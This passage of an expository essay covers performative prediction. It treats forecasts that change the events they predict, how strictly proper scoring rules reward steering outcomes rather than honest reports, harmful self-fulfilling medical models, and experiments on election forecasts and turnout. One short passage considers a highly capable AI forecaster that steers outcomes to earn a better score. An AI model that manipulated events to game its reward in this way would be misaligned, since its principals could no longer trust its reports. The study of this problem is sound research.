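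The jump depends on the officials following a rigid rule that the forecaster knows. If she instead thinks their threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of an outbreak falls steadily from 100% to 0% as her report rises through that range. This makes f continuous, with a fixed point at 50%. However, a forecast of 50% mostly reflects her uncertainty about the officials, and a small error would make it inaccurate, since reporting 51% would lower the chance of an outbreak to 45%.

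Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a conditional forecast. The forecaster can then correctly say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. They also note that some Covid-19 forecasters avoided most of the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect.

The problem also arises in less artificial settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Even an otherwise well-behaved economy might have no statistically correct public prediction, unless predictions used only a very narrow class of data.

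*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives a more optimistic answer, that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. This is compatible with the distancing example because the result uses a different idea of accuracy, *outcome indistinguishability*. Roughly, it requires that a set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

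A forecaster can pass some tests of this kind without reporting a fixed point. Suppose she faces the same officials many times and alternates between 49% and 51%. Outbreaks then happen half the time, and her average forecast is 50%, so a test that compares the two finds no error, even though each forecast was off by 51 percentage points. This kind of accuracy would be little help to an official deciding what to do about a particular outbreak.

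### Choosing among several accurate forecasts

The bank example has the opposite problem, because 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. A forecaster can honestly report any of them, so honesty alone does not determine which one she should report.

The 60% forecast is less stable than the other two. Near 60%, a small change in the report changes the probability of a run by about 1.2 times as much. If the newspaper starts slightly above 60% and keeps updating to match the latest probability, its forecast will drift up towards 90%, or down towards 10% if it starts slightly below. Near those two fixed points, a small change in the report produces a smaller change in the probability, so repeated updates shrink any small error.

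The Brier score also favours the outer two. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues show that among fixed points, a strictly proper rule always gives the highest expected score to either the lowest or the highest.

This follows from the convexity of G. At a fixed point p, her expected score is G(p). The middle forecast is a weighted average of the outer ones, since 60% = 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 90%. On a strictly convex curve, the height at an average is always below the average of the heights, so

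G(0.6) < 0.375 · G(0.1) + 0.625 · G(0.9)

The right-hand side is at most the larger of G(0.1) and G(0.9), so at least one of the outer forecasts must score better than the 60% forecast. The same argument applies to any fixed point between two others.

The shape of G determines which outer forecast the forecaster prefers. Under a rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically, such as the Brier or logarithmic rule, she prefers the fixed point further from 50%. For this bank, 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%, so she is indifferent between them, although the difference matters a great deal to the depositors.

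The principal can break the tie by paying the forecaster a small bonus if there is no run. The bonus may need to be larger if the fixed points are not symmetric. If the highest one were 95% instead of 90%, the forecaster's expected Brier score would be better there than at 10% by about 0.04, and only a bonus of more than 0.05 would make her prefer 10%. A principal-aligned rule, such as the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for no run, never favours the fixed point with the higher chance of a run.

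The bonus helps only if the principal knows which outcome she wants. It also affects only how the forecaster ranks the fixed points, and the forecaster's best-scoring report is usually not a fixed point, even when only one fixed point exists.

Oesterheld and colleagues recognise that a principal might care about more than honesty, especially if the forecaster is a highly capable AI system. Ideally, they would want such a system to ignore its influence on the world. If it does reliably report fixed points, they suggest that the principal could try to use it only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point.

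### Accurate predictions that harm patients

An accurate forecast can be harmful even if nobody chose it to get a good score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in medicine, where doctors use statistical models to decide whom to treat.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken radiotherapy away from the patients it helped.

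Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy. Six-month survival is 60% for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For those with fast-growing tumours, it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The model correctly learns from past records to predict 60% and 40%. After the hospital adopts it, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%.

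A common check on such models would make this look like a success. It measures *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks patients, usually by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that for a model with only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of patients who died who had the lower one.

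With the numbers above, both shares are 60% before the change, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards the shares are 75% and 67%, and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model ranks patients better because the group predicted to do badly now does even worse.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions. In their setting, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. They then use a model to divide patients into two groups by a single feature and treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of some outcome, such as survival. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the chance of that outcome in either group, the AUC after the change will be at least as high as before.

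If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, the new policy harms a group exactly when it withdraws a treatment that was helping them or introduces one that makes them worse. The radiotherapy policy is an example of the first case. Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on past patients, so a model that has passed every test on historical data can still cause this harm.

In simulations, the researchers found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their results don't show how often such harm happens in hospitals.

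A model's AUC can fall because its warnings help patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. If the doctors respond with fluids and medication, many of the predicted emergencies never happen. The model then appears to exaggerate the risk, and the hospital might stop using it even though it helped prevent those emergencies.

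In van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, a change in the AUC can show whether the model helped or harmed patients, but only to someone who knows what the doctors did before:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | What they did before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
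| High-risk patients | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

The pattern arises because treatment changes for only one of the two groups. The AUC rises when the groups' outcomes move further apart, whether the healthier group improves or the sicker group gets worse.

Discrimination is a weaker requirement than the fixed-point standard, because a model can rank patients correctly and still get their probabilities wrong. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for a group of patients, but only 20% survived. Checking its *calibration*, by comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would have revealed the gap.

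But good calibration isn't evidence that a model is helping either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed patients' outcomes. Each group of patients either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different one that leaves the group's outcomes the same.

Calibration can also hide harm if the hospital updates the model. Suppose the hospital retrains the radiotherapy model on the new records, and the model now predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors still withhold radiotherapy from these patients, and 20% of them survive. The prediction is now a fixed point and calibrated, but half of the patients who would have survived with radiotherapy die.

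Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After the hospital has excluded enough similar patients, it retrains the model, which now predicts 0%. Since these patients don't get ECMO, the new prediction also comes true.

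Balcarcel and colleagues add that the hospital might never notice if ECMO improved. Suppose better machines would let 15% of these patients survive. A prediction of 15% would then be another fixed point, because it is above the threshold and so the patients would get the treatment. But the hospital has no recent records of such patients on ECMO, so the model would keep correctly predicting 0%.

Both groups of researchers recommend testing whether a model helps by randomly giving some doctors or hospitals access to it and comparing patient outcomes between those with access and those without. These trials are expensive and can take years. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that patients and treatments may change so much during a trial that the hospital needs to update the model and test it again.

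## Why the best-scoring report differs from the honest one

Even if only one accurate forecast exists and the forecaster knows what it is, she can usually get a higher expected score under a strictly proper rule by reporting a slightly inaccurate one. A small misreport lowers her score almost not at all through inaccuracy, and it can raise her score more by making the event more predictable.

The tangent formula for proper rules shows how this happens. Once f(p), the probability that follows from her report, takes the place of the fixed belief q, her expected score is

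V(p) = G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p)

If she raises her report slightly, this score changes at the rate

V′(p) = G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

(Differentiating also produces a G′(p) and a −G′(p), which cancel.) Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same formula for any number of outcomes.

The accuracy term is G″(p)(f(p) − p). G″ is positive for the usual scoring rules, so this term favours a higher report when the event is more likely than she reports and a lower one when it is less likely. The term is zero at a fixed point.

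f′(p)G′(p) is the steering term, which pays her for moving the event. Here f′(p) measures how strongly the event responds to her report, and G′(p) is her stake in the outcome, meaning how much more she earns if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, a report of 70% earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so her stake is 0.40. She is in the position of someone who has bet on the event and can also affect it.

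At a fixed point between 0 and 100%, the steering term is usually not zero. V is then still rising or falling at the honest report, so some nearby report scores better.

Machine-learning researchers study the same trade-off in models that affect the people they make predictions about. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls the best-scoring choice *performatively optimal*, and illustrates it with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A 2023 survey with the same main title distinguishes *learning* from *steering*. An online platform can reduce its prediction error by learning what its customers like, or by steering them towards habits that suit its objectives.

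### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a charity appeal will reach its target, and donors prefer to support appeals that look likely to succeed. The chance of success is

f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p

Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of the outcome by 0.2 percentage points. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 70%, since 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.7.

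Under the Brier score, G′(p) = 2p − 1 and G″(p) = 2, so

V′(p) = 2(0.56 − 0.8p) + 0.2(2p − 1) = 0.92 − 1.2p

At the honest report of 70%, the accuracy term is zero and the steering term is 0.08. Her expected score therefore keeps rising as she raises her report above 70%, until V′ reaches zero at p = 76.7%.

| Report | Chance of success | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected score |
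|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.0000 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 71% | 70.2% | 0.0001 | 0.2092 | −0.2093 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | −0.2073 |
| 80% | 72.0% | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | −0.2080 |
| 90% | 74.0% | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | −0.2180 |

Raising the report from 70% to 71% reduces the loss from uncertainty by more than 12 times the amount it adds to the loss from inaccuracy. But the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the gap between the report and the event's actual probability, so further exaggeration eventually lowers the expected score. Any report between 70% and 83.3% has a higher expected score than the honest report of 70%.

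The forecaster gains only 0.0027 by exaggerating, so even a mild dislike of lying might keep her honest. But a principal who picks forecasters by their average Brier score will prefer the one who exaggerates. To notice the problem, the principal would have to check calibration and find that appeals with a forecast of 76.7% succeed only 71.3% of the time.

Now suppose donors keep their money when they think an appeal will succeed without them. The chance of success is f(p) = 0.84 − 0.2p, whose only fixed point is still 70%. The steering term is now negative at 70%, and V′(p) = 1.88 − 2.8p. The best report is 67.1%, which gives the appeal a 70.6% chance of success and scores −0.2089. The forecaster understates the appeal's chance of success so that donors keep giving.

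In both cases she makes success more likely than it would be after an honest forecast, and so pushes it further from 50%. This holds for any influence function that has a fixed point. If p̂ is her best report and p* is any fixed point, then

G(f(p̂)) ≥ S(p̂, f(p̂)) ≥ G(p*)

The left inequality holds because the rule is proper. Given the probability that p̂ brings about, reporting that probability would score at least as well as p̂. The right inequality holds because p̂ is her best report. Under a symmetric rule, the event's probability therefore ends up at least as far from 50% as it would after any honest forecast.

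### When exaggeration reaches certainty

If donors respond more strongly, with f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p, the fixed point is still 70%. But V′(p) is 0.2 for every report, because the accuracy term falls exactly as fast as the steering term rises. The forecaster therefore reports 100%, although she knows this gives the appeal only an 85% chance. She expects a score of −0.15, compared with −0.21 for the honest report of 70%.

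For a straight-line influence function with slope α below one half, the best Brier report satisfies

p̂ − 0.5 = (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) × (p* − 0.5)

as long as this gives a number between 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.2, her report is a third further from 50% than the honest one. With a fixed point of 70%, she already reports certainty once the slope reaches 0.375.

The Brier score allows a claim of certainty because its largest penalty is 1. At a 15% risk of failure, that claim adds only 0.15 to her expected penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a failure would be infinite, so any risk of failure rules out the claim. In the derivative, G″(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) grows much faster near 100% than G′(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the accuracy term outweighs the term containing G′(p) before her report reaches 100%.

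The logarithmic rule doesn't make her honest, however. With the same donors, her best report is about 90%, but that report gives the appeal only about an 80% chance of succeeding.

### Chan's results on drift and reversion

The appeal with a slope of 0.2 is an example of Chan's drift model. Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically, reporting the original probability q is not even locally optimal for any q strictly between 0% and 100% other than 50%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster overstates probabilities above 50% and understates those below it.

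Chan also lets the principal audit the forecaster and fine her for misreporting. In this model, the expected fine grows smoothly from zero as her report moves away from q. No fine of this kind makes her completely honest, however large it is, because the fine for a tiny misreport is negligible compared with the gain from steering. In the charity example, an expected fine equal to the squared gap between her report and 70% lowers her best report from 76.7% to 72.5%. A fine proportional to the gap itself could stop her from exaggerating, because even the smallest exaggeration would be fined at the full rate, but the auditor would have to know that the honest answer was 70%.

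In the reversion model, where confident forecasts backfire, the forecaster understates the favourite's chances instead. The candidate in the earlier example had an 80% chance before anyone published a forecast, and the fixed point was 73%. The report with the best expected Brier score is 68%, below both figures. Publishing it leaves her with a 76% chance because fewer of her supporters become complacent.

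Chan simulated the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules (the last is another standard strictly proper rule) and found the same general pattern for all three. Under reversion, forecasters understated probabilities above 50% and overstated those below it. The quadratic and spherical rules kept reports closer to q than the logarithmic rule did, but under drift no rule was closest for every q. A principal who doesn't know how people will react therefore can't tell which of these rules would distort reports least.

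### No strictly proper rule is immune

No strictly proper rule avoids the problem in every case, even if people's reactions are mild. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1. For every strictly proper rule and every probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an influence function whose only fixed point is p* but under which another report scores better. Under this function, any change in the forecaster's report changes the probability by a smaller amount.

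Their proof starts from an event whose probability always equals the report. Every report is then honest, and since G is strictly convex, some other report p′ earns more than p*. They then weaken the influence very slightly, to

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)p*, with α just below 1

Now p* is the only accurate report. But p′ is only slightly inaccurate, so its expected score has barely changed. If α is close enough to 1, p′ still has a higher expected score than p*.

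For example, if p* is 50% and α is 0.9, a report of 90% leads to a probability of 86%. Its expected Brier score is about −0.12, compared with −0.25 for the honest report.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best report can be nearly accurate and still very far from the fixed point. In their example, the only fixed point is 80%, and each percentage point the report drops below that lowers the event's probability by 0.97 points. A report of 0% therefore brings the probability down to 2.4%. This is the best report under the Brier score, with an expected score of −0.024, compared with −0.16 for reporting 80%. The forecaster is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but the event is almost 78 points less likely than after the honest report of 80%.

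Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result that allows people to react to forecasts in almost any way. Suppose an event has a 50% chance after every report except 80%, which raises its chance to 90%. Under the Brier score, the honest report of 50% scores −0.25, but a report of 80% scores −0.10 on average. A similar problem arises whenever a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable event scores better than a perfect forecast of an unpredictable one. Their theorem also covers conditional forecasts, even when the forecaster can influence only which action people take and not the correct answers.

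### How often honesty is optimal

Proposition 1 only shows that bad influence functions exist for every rule, so they could still be rare. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider a random influence function and prove in Theorem 2 that, with probability 1, no fixed point strictly inside the range of possible forecasts is also a best-scoring report.

The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable, and that the random influence function is smooth. It also assumes that at any report, the function's value and slope have a joint probability density with a fixed upper limit, so no exact combination of value and slope has positive probability. One example of such a function is a smooth Gaussian process, a standard model of random curves, restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

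For two outcomes, the proof follows from the formula for V′. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, V′ must be zero. If that report is also a fixed point, the accuracy term vanishes, so either G′(p) or f′(p) must be zero. Because G is strictly convex, G′ is zero at no more than one point, and a random curve f has probability zero of having a fixed point exactly there. The curve also has probability zero of being flat at a fixed point, because the same p would have to satisfy both f(p) = p and f′(p) = 0.

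The best-scoring report can differ only slightly from the honest one. If the charity appeal still had a fixed point of 70% but the slope of f were only 0.01, the best Brier report would be 70.2%. That report is still dishonest in the theorem's sense, but few principals would care about so small a difference.

Its assumptions also exclude some realistic cases. If readers ignore small differences between forecasts, f can be flat around the fixed point, which makes the steering term zero there. The classical case, where f is constant, is one example of a flat f.

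The probability of the outcome can also jump rather than change smoothly with the forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a town has a 40% chance of flooding, and officials will put up barriers that reduce it to 10% if the forecast is above 60%. The honest forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of −0.24. A forecast of 61% would trigger the barriers but score only −0.35, so the forecaster does best by being honest. If the threshold were 45%, she could report 46% and score −0.22. She would then do better by exaggerating, even though small changes around the honest forecast don't affect the chance of flooding.

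### Forecasts of 50% and of certainty

Under a symmetric rule, the steering term is also zero at a fixed point of 50%. A report of 50% earns the same score whether or not the event happens, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event slightly more or less likely.

Honesty is optimal only if the forecaster's influence is weak enough. In Chan's drift model without audits, where α is the strength of that influence, the second derivative of the expected Brier score is 4α − 2, so a report of 50% is the best one when α is below one half and the worst when α is above it. With α = 0.8, for example, a report of 100% gives the event a 90% chance and earns −0.10, compared with −0.25 for the honest report of 50%.

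Machine-learning models can have the same problem. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for a range of fairly strong influences, methods for finding stable predictions end up at the point with the highest expected loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a model's predictions can satisfy every bounded calibration test and still have the largest possible squared error among the available models. Such a model correctly describes the outcomes it brings about but explains none of the variation in them.

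A principal could use the exception at 50% only if she already knew the fixed point, which is the forecast she is paying for. In the charity example, she could use the Brier score but deduct 0.40 whenever the appeal succeeds. A report of 70% would then earn −0.49 whether or not the appeal succeeded, and honesty would be optimal. But if the fixed point were actually 60%, with the same slope, the forecaster would report 56.7% and make success slightly less likely than an honest report would.

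Theorem 2 also excludes fixed points at 0 and 100%. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 or 100% that turns out to be correct scores 0, the highest score possible. If announcing that a bank run was certain made it certain, that announcement would be honest and no other report would score higher.

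## How large the misreport is, and whether another scoring rule can remove it

The size of the forecaster's misreport follows from the same derivative that shows why she misreports. If her best report p lies strictly between 0 and 100%, then V′(p) is zero there, and rearranging the formula gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is her error, the gap between her report and the chance it brings about. The right side is her influence times her stake in the outcome (the slope of G), divided by the curvature of G. Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues gives a corresponding upper limit on the error for any number of outcomes. They prove it by considering a small step from her report towards the probabilities it brings about. The step makes her more accurate, but it can't raise her score, because her report was already the best one. So she must lose at least as much from steering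 the outcome less favourably as she gains from accuracy, and her influence and stake limit how much she can lose that way.

Under the Brier score, the stake is 2p − 1 and the curvature is 2, so for a yes-or-no event the error is at most the influence slope times the report's distance from 50%. In the charity example, the slope is 0.2 and the best report of 76.7% is 26.7 points above 50%. The formula gives an error of 5.3 points, which equals the gap between the report and the resulting probability of 71.3%, before rounding. When the best report is 0 or 100%, the formula gives only an upper bound on the error, because the forecaster might have gone past that endpoint if the scale allowed it.

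Paying the forecaster more doesn't reduce the error, since doubling every payment doubles both the stake and the curvature. A bonus for one outcome changes only the stake and can make the error much larger. Suppose the charity's principal worries about sabotage and adds a bonus of 1 for success, which makes the Brier score principal-aligned. The stake is now 2p, so the error is 0.2 times the report. The forecaster reports 93.3% for an appeal that then has a 74.7% chance of success. She exaggerates because the bonus gives her a reason to help the appeal, and a higher report helps it.

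### Brier and logarithmic errors compared

The influence slope, L, is the most the event's chance can change when the report changes by 1 point. Under the Brier score, the error is at most L/2. For the logarithmic rule, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gives a limit of about 0.22L, less than half as much.

Theorem 4 of Oesterheld and colleagues also limits how far the report p can be from the honest forecast p*. If L is below 1, this distance is at most the error divided by 1 − L. The distance from p to p* is at most the error, which is the distance from p to f(p), plus the distance from f(p) to p*. The distance from f(p) to p* is in turn at most L times the distance from p to p*. In the charity example, 5.3 divided by 0.8 gives 6.7 points, which is again the actual distance.

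| Influence slope L | Brier: largest error | Brier: largest distance from p* | Logarithmic: largest error | Logarithmic: largest distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 5.6 points | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 12.5 points | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 50 points | 11 points | 22 points |

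The bound on the distance between the best report and the honest one becomes useless as L approaches 1. No strictly proper rule avoids this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any such rule, some influence function with a slope just below 1 puts the two reports almost 100 points apart.

Measuring the misreport in percentage points also understates the problem for rare events. Suppose a disaster has an honest forecast of 1%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises its chance by 0.2 points. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster does best by reporting 0.42%, which leaves the chance at 0.88%. She is off by less than half a point, but the disaster is about twice as likely as she reports. The Brier score is worse, because she would report zero.

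### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how often errors come close to these limits. They began with yes-or-no events and linear influence functions with slopes from 0 to 1. For each slope up to 0.5, the error reaches the theoretical maximum at some value of the fixed point, which is the honest forecast. With a slope of 0.2 and a fixed point of 87.5%, for example, a forecaster paid by the Brier score reports 100%, and the event then has a 90% chance. For steeper slopes the largest error shrinks, because she cannot report more than 100% and the event's probability follows her report more closely.

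They then simulated the Brier score with five outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that would result if the forecaster reported that outcome as certain. If a report spread its weight over several outcomes, the resulting probabilities were the average of those draws, weighted by the report. They generated 1,000 of these influence functions and stopped 52 runs that took longer than 120 seconds, which left 948.

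The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the resulting ones. A forecaster who overstates the probability of one outcome by 7 percentage points and understates another by 7 makes an error of about this size. The quartiles were 0.042, 0.076 and 0.138, so a quarter of the errors were roughly as large as a 10-point shift between two outcomes, or larger. The average distance from the honest forecast was 0.152.

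The limit based on influence alone exceeded these errors by an average of 0.404, because it allows for a forecaster who declares one outcome certain, and most best reports were less extreme. Using the report's actual distance from an even spread over the five outcomes reduced the average excess to 0.064. A principal can calculate this tighter limit only after she has the report, and she still needs to know how strong the forecaster's influence is. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the honest forecast's distance from an even spread (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31).

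The average of 0.100 is not an estimate for real forecasts. The random draws gave the forecaster a lot of influence, with an average slope of roughly 0.56, judging by the reported errors and limits. Real influence may be much weaker, and it may jump at a threshold or have several fixed points, which these linear models leave out. The 52 unfinished runs might also have had unusual errors.

### Exponential rules for yes-or-no events

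Since the error depends on the stake divided by the curvature, the principal could look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. Theorem 5 of Oesterheld and colleagues uses the curve

G(p) = e^(Kp) / K

where K is a number the principal chooses. Its slope is e^(Kp) and its curvature is K · e^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K for every report, and the error is at most L/K. If the principal knows that L is at most 0.2 and can tolerate an error of 1 point, she sets K to 20. The charity's forecaster then reports 71.25%, and the appeal has a 70.25% chance. The rule is strictly proper, and it even works when L is above 1, although the forecast may then be accurate without being close to any particular fixed point.

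The drawback is that accuracy matters far more at high probabilities than at low ones. Suppose K is 20 and the principal scales the payments so that overstating a 20% chance by 5 points costs the forecaster 1 cent on average. The same overstatement costs her about $4 if the true chance is 50%, and more than $1,600 if it is 80%. If the principal wants an error of at most a tenth of a point, K has to be 200, which makes the cost at 80% about 10⁵² times the cost at 20%.

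Few people would put much effort into a forecast worth a cent. Oesterheld and colleagues expect a similar problem with an AI model trained on such a rule. The model might predict much worse near 50% than near 67%.

The exponential rule also always rewards the forecaster for making the event happen. In the bank example, it would lead her to prefer the 90% chance of a run to the 10% one, and her forecast would be nearly accurate. The principal can reverse this incentive by applying the same rule to the event not happening.

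A different formula can reduce the variation in stakes but not remove it. For example, the principal could add the exponential rule to its mirror image, so that the forecaster has no stake at 50%. With K at 20, the error stays within the same limit, and a 5-point overstatement lowers the forecaster's expected score about 320 times as much at 80% as at 50%. That is still a large difference, though smaller than the 400 times under the original rule. Misreports of the same size away from 50% now also lower the expected score equally at 20% and 80%.

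Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that every rule with a tight guarantee has this defect. Roughly, this is because curvature is the rate at which the stake changes. If the curvature must always be at least K times the stake, the stake must grow exponentially at a rate of at least K.

Their proof uses influence functions that fall steeply as the report rises. Suppose the forecaster already gains if the event happens. She can then make the event more likely by lowering her report a little, so the rule must deter her by making her stake noticeably smaller at the lower report. Because the principal doesn't know where the steep part is, the rule has to do this at almost every probability, and the increases multiply. With L at 1 and a permitted error of 1 point, the stake must grow by at least half for every 2 points the report rises, or about 130-fold over 24 points. This happens even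 if the principal only cares about forecasts between 25% and 75%.

### Three or more outcomes

Theorem 7 shows that with more than two outcomes, for any given strength of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, however uneven its stakes.

Suppose the honest forecast for the earlier product launch is 60% on time, 20% late and 20% cancelled, and the team works harder when cancellation looks like a serious threat. Each point that the forecaster moves from "late" to "cancelled" raises the chance of an on-time launch by 0.2 points, taken equally from the other two outcomes. Under the Brier score for three outcomes, her best report is about 60.8% on time, 15.5% late and 23.7% cancelled. The launch then has a 60.8% chance of being on time, as she reports, and a 19.6% chance of each of the other two outcomes. She misreports only how the remaining probability divides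 between late and cancelled, and doing so raises the chance of an on-time launch, the outcome she can predict best.

With two outcomes, her report and the event's probability can only move up or down the same scale, so a steeper curve penalizes every misreport. With three outcomes, she can misreport in one direction while the probabilities move in another. A forecast is then a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above the triangle. Contour lines on this surface connect honest forecasts that earn the same expected score.

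Suppose the forecaster's misreport moves her along a contour line while her influence moves the event's true probabilities uphill. Her gain from influence is the steepness of the surface times how far the probabilities move uphill. Her loss from the misreport is proportional to the steepness times how far the contour bends away from a straight line. If the principal makes the surface steeper or flatter, the gain and loss change in the same proportion, so only a sharply bending contour would deter the misreport.

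The contours can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues place a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle and take the contour that touches it from outside at its highest point. Near that point, the contour can't bend more sharply than the circle, so a short stretch of it is nearly straight. They then construct an influence function that makes a misreport along this stretch profitable.

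The theorem gives a weak lower bound on the unavoidable error. When influence is weak, the proof rules out only a guaranteed maximum error below about 0.013L. If L is 0.2, that is roughly a quarter of a percentage point, too little for most principals to notice. With three outcomes, the Brier score guarantees an error of at most 0.82L, more than 60 times as much. Some other rule might do far better than the Brier score, but the theorem doesn't show how much better.

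A principal who only needs to know whether the launch will be on time can avoid the problem by asking just that, because the forecaster then cannot misreport how the remaining probability is split among the other outcomes.

### How strongly published forecasts move events

All these guarantees depend on L, so a principal needs some idea of how strongly people react to forecasts. To measure the slope directly, a researcher would have to randomly assign different forecasts to similar events, publish them, and compare how often the events happen.

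Some election research comes fairly close to this design, but it measures how many people vote rather than who wins. In *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost her $1, and she gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, she saw her team's projected vote share and its chance of winning. She believed these came from a poll of the players, but the researchers drew them at random.

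Players voted less when the forecast chance of winning was further from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

This result does not determine an influence slope, because the outcome depends on whose supporters stay home. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players reacted differently when their team was ahead than when it was behind. If both sides of a close election lose voters at the same rate, the forecast changes turnout but not the winner, and the slope is zero.

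Westwood and colleagues nevertheless suspect that forecasts hurt the leading candidate more. In a survey experiment with 4,151 people, probabilities made respondents more certain of the result than vote shares did, especially when the candidate they agreed with was ahead. Forecasts were also more prominent in media with liberal audiences before the 2016 US election, when the forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton.

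The slope is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a candidate is projected to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, which gives her an 84% chance of winning. Suppose also that turnout is 60% on both sides, and that a forecast 20 points more confident lowers turnout among her supporters by 3.4 points without affecting her opponent's. Her vote share would fall to about 50.5% and her chance of winning to about 61%. The slope would then be about −1.2, steeper than the roughly −0.55 in Chan's example of a favourite whose supporters become complacent. If only a tenth as many supporters stay at home, the slope is about −0.09. With that slope, a forecaster scored by the Brier rule would understate the chance of a candidate near 80% by a little under 3 points.

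So the experiment is compatible with anything from no influence on the winner to very strong influence, even if people behave in real elections as they did in the game. That assumption is doubtful, because the players had little reason to vote except money, and a real campaign gives people many other signs of how close the race is. To address the concern that their electorates were unrealistically small, Westwood and colleagues varied the number of other participants they told players about, from about 30 to 500. Group size made no detectable difference, but even 500 is far smaller than a national electorate.

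The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) reviewed the argument over the paper in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the survey experiment were underconfident after seeing a probability. Gelman saw no evidence for this, but the paper's figures offer some. Respondents who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put her chance at only 70% on average. They also expected her to get 65% of the vote, when the equivalent projection was 55%. If people decide whether to vote by how close they expect the count to be, they could stay at home even though they are underconfident about the winner.

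Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had meanwhile run four studies with a total of 854 participants and found no significant effect of the forecast's format on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). Westwood's team replied that 93% of the respondents in their own survey said they would vote, which leaves little room to detect an effect on intentions. That is a fair explanation for the null result, but it leaves the game as the main experimental evidence. Urminsky also made an argument that bears directly on the slope. He said that probabilities distort people's impressions only a little in a close race, and that a great many people would have to stay at home to change the winner in a lopsided one. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

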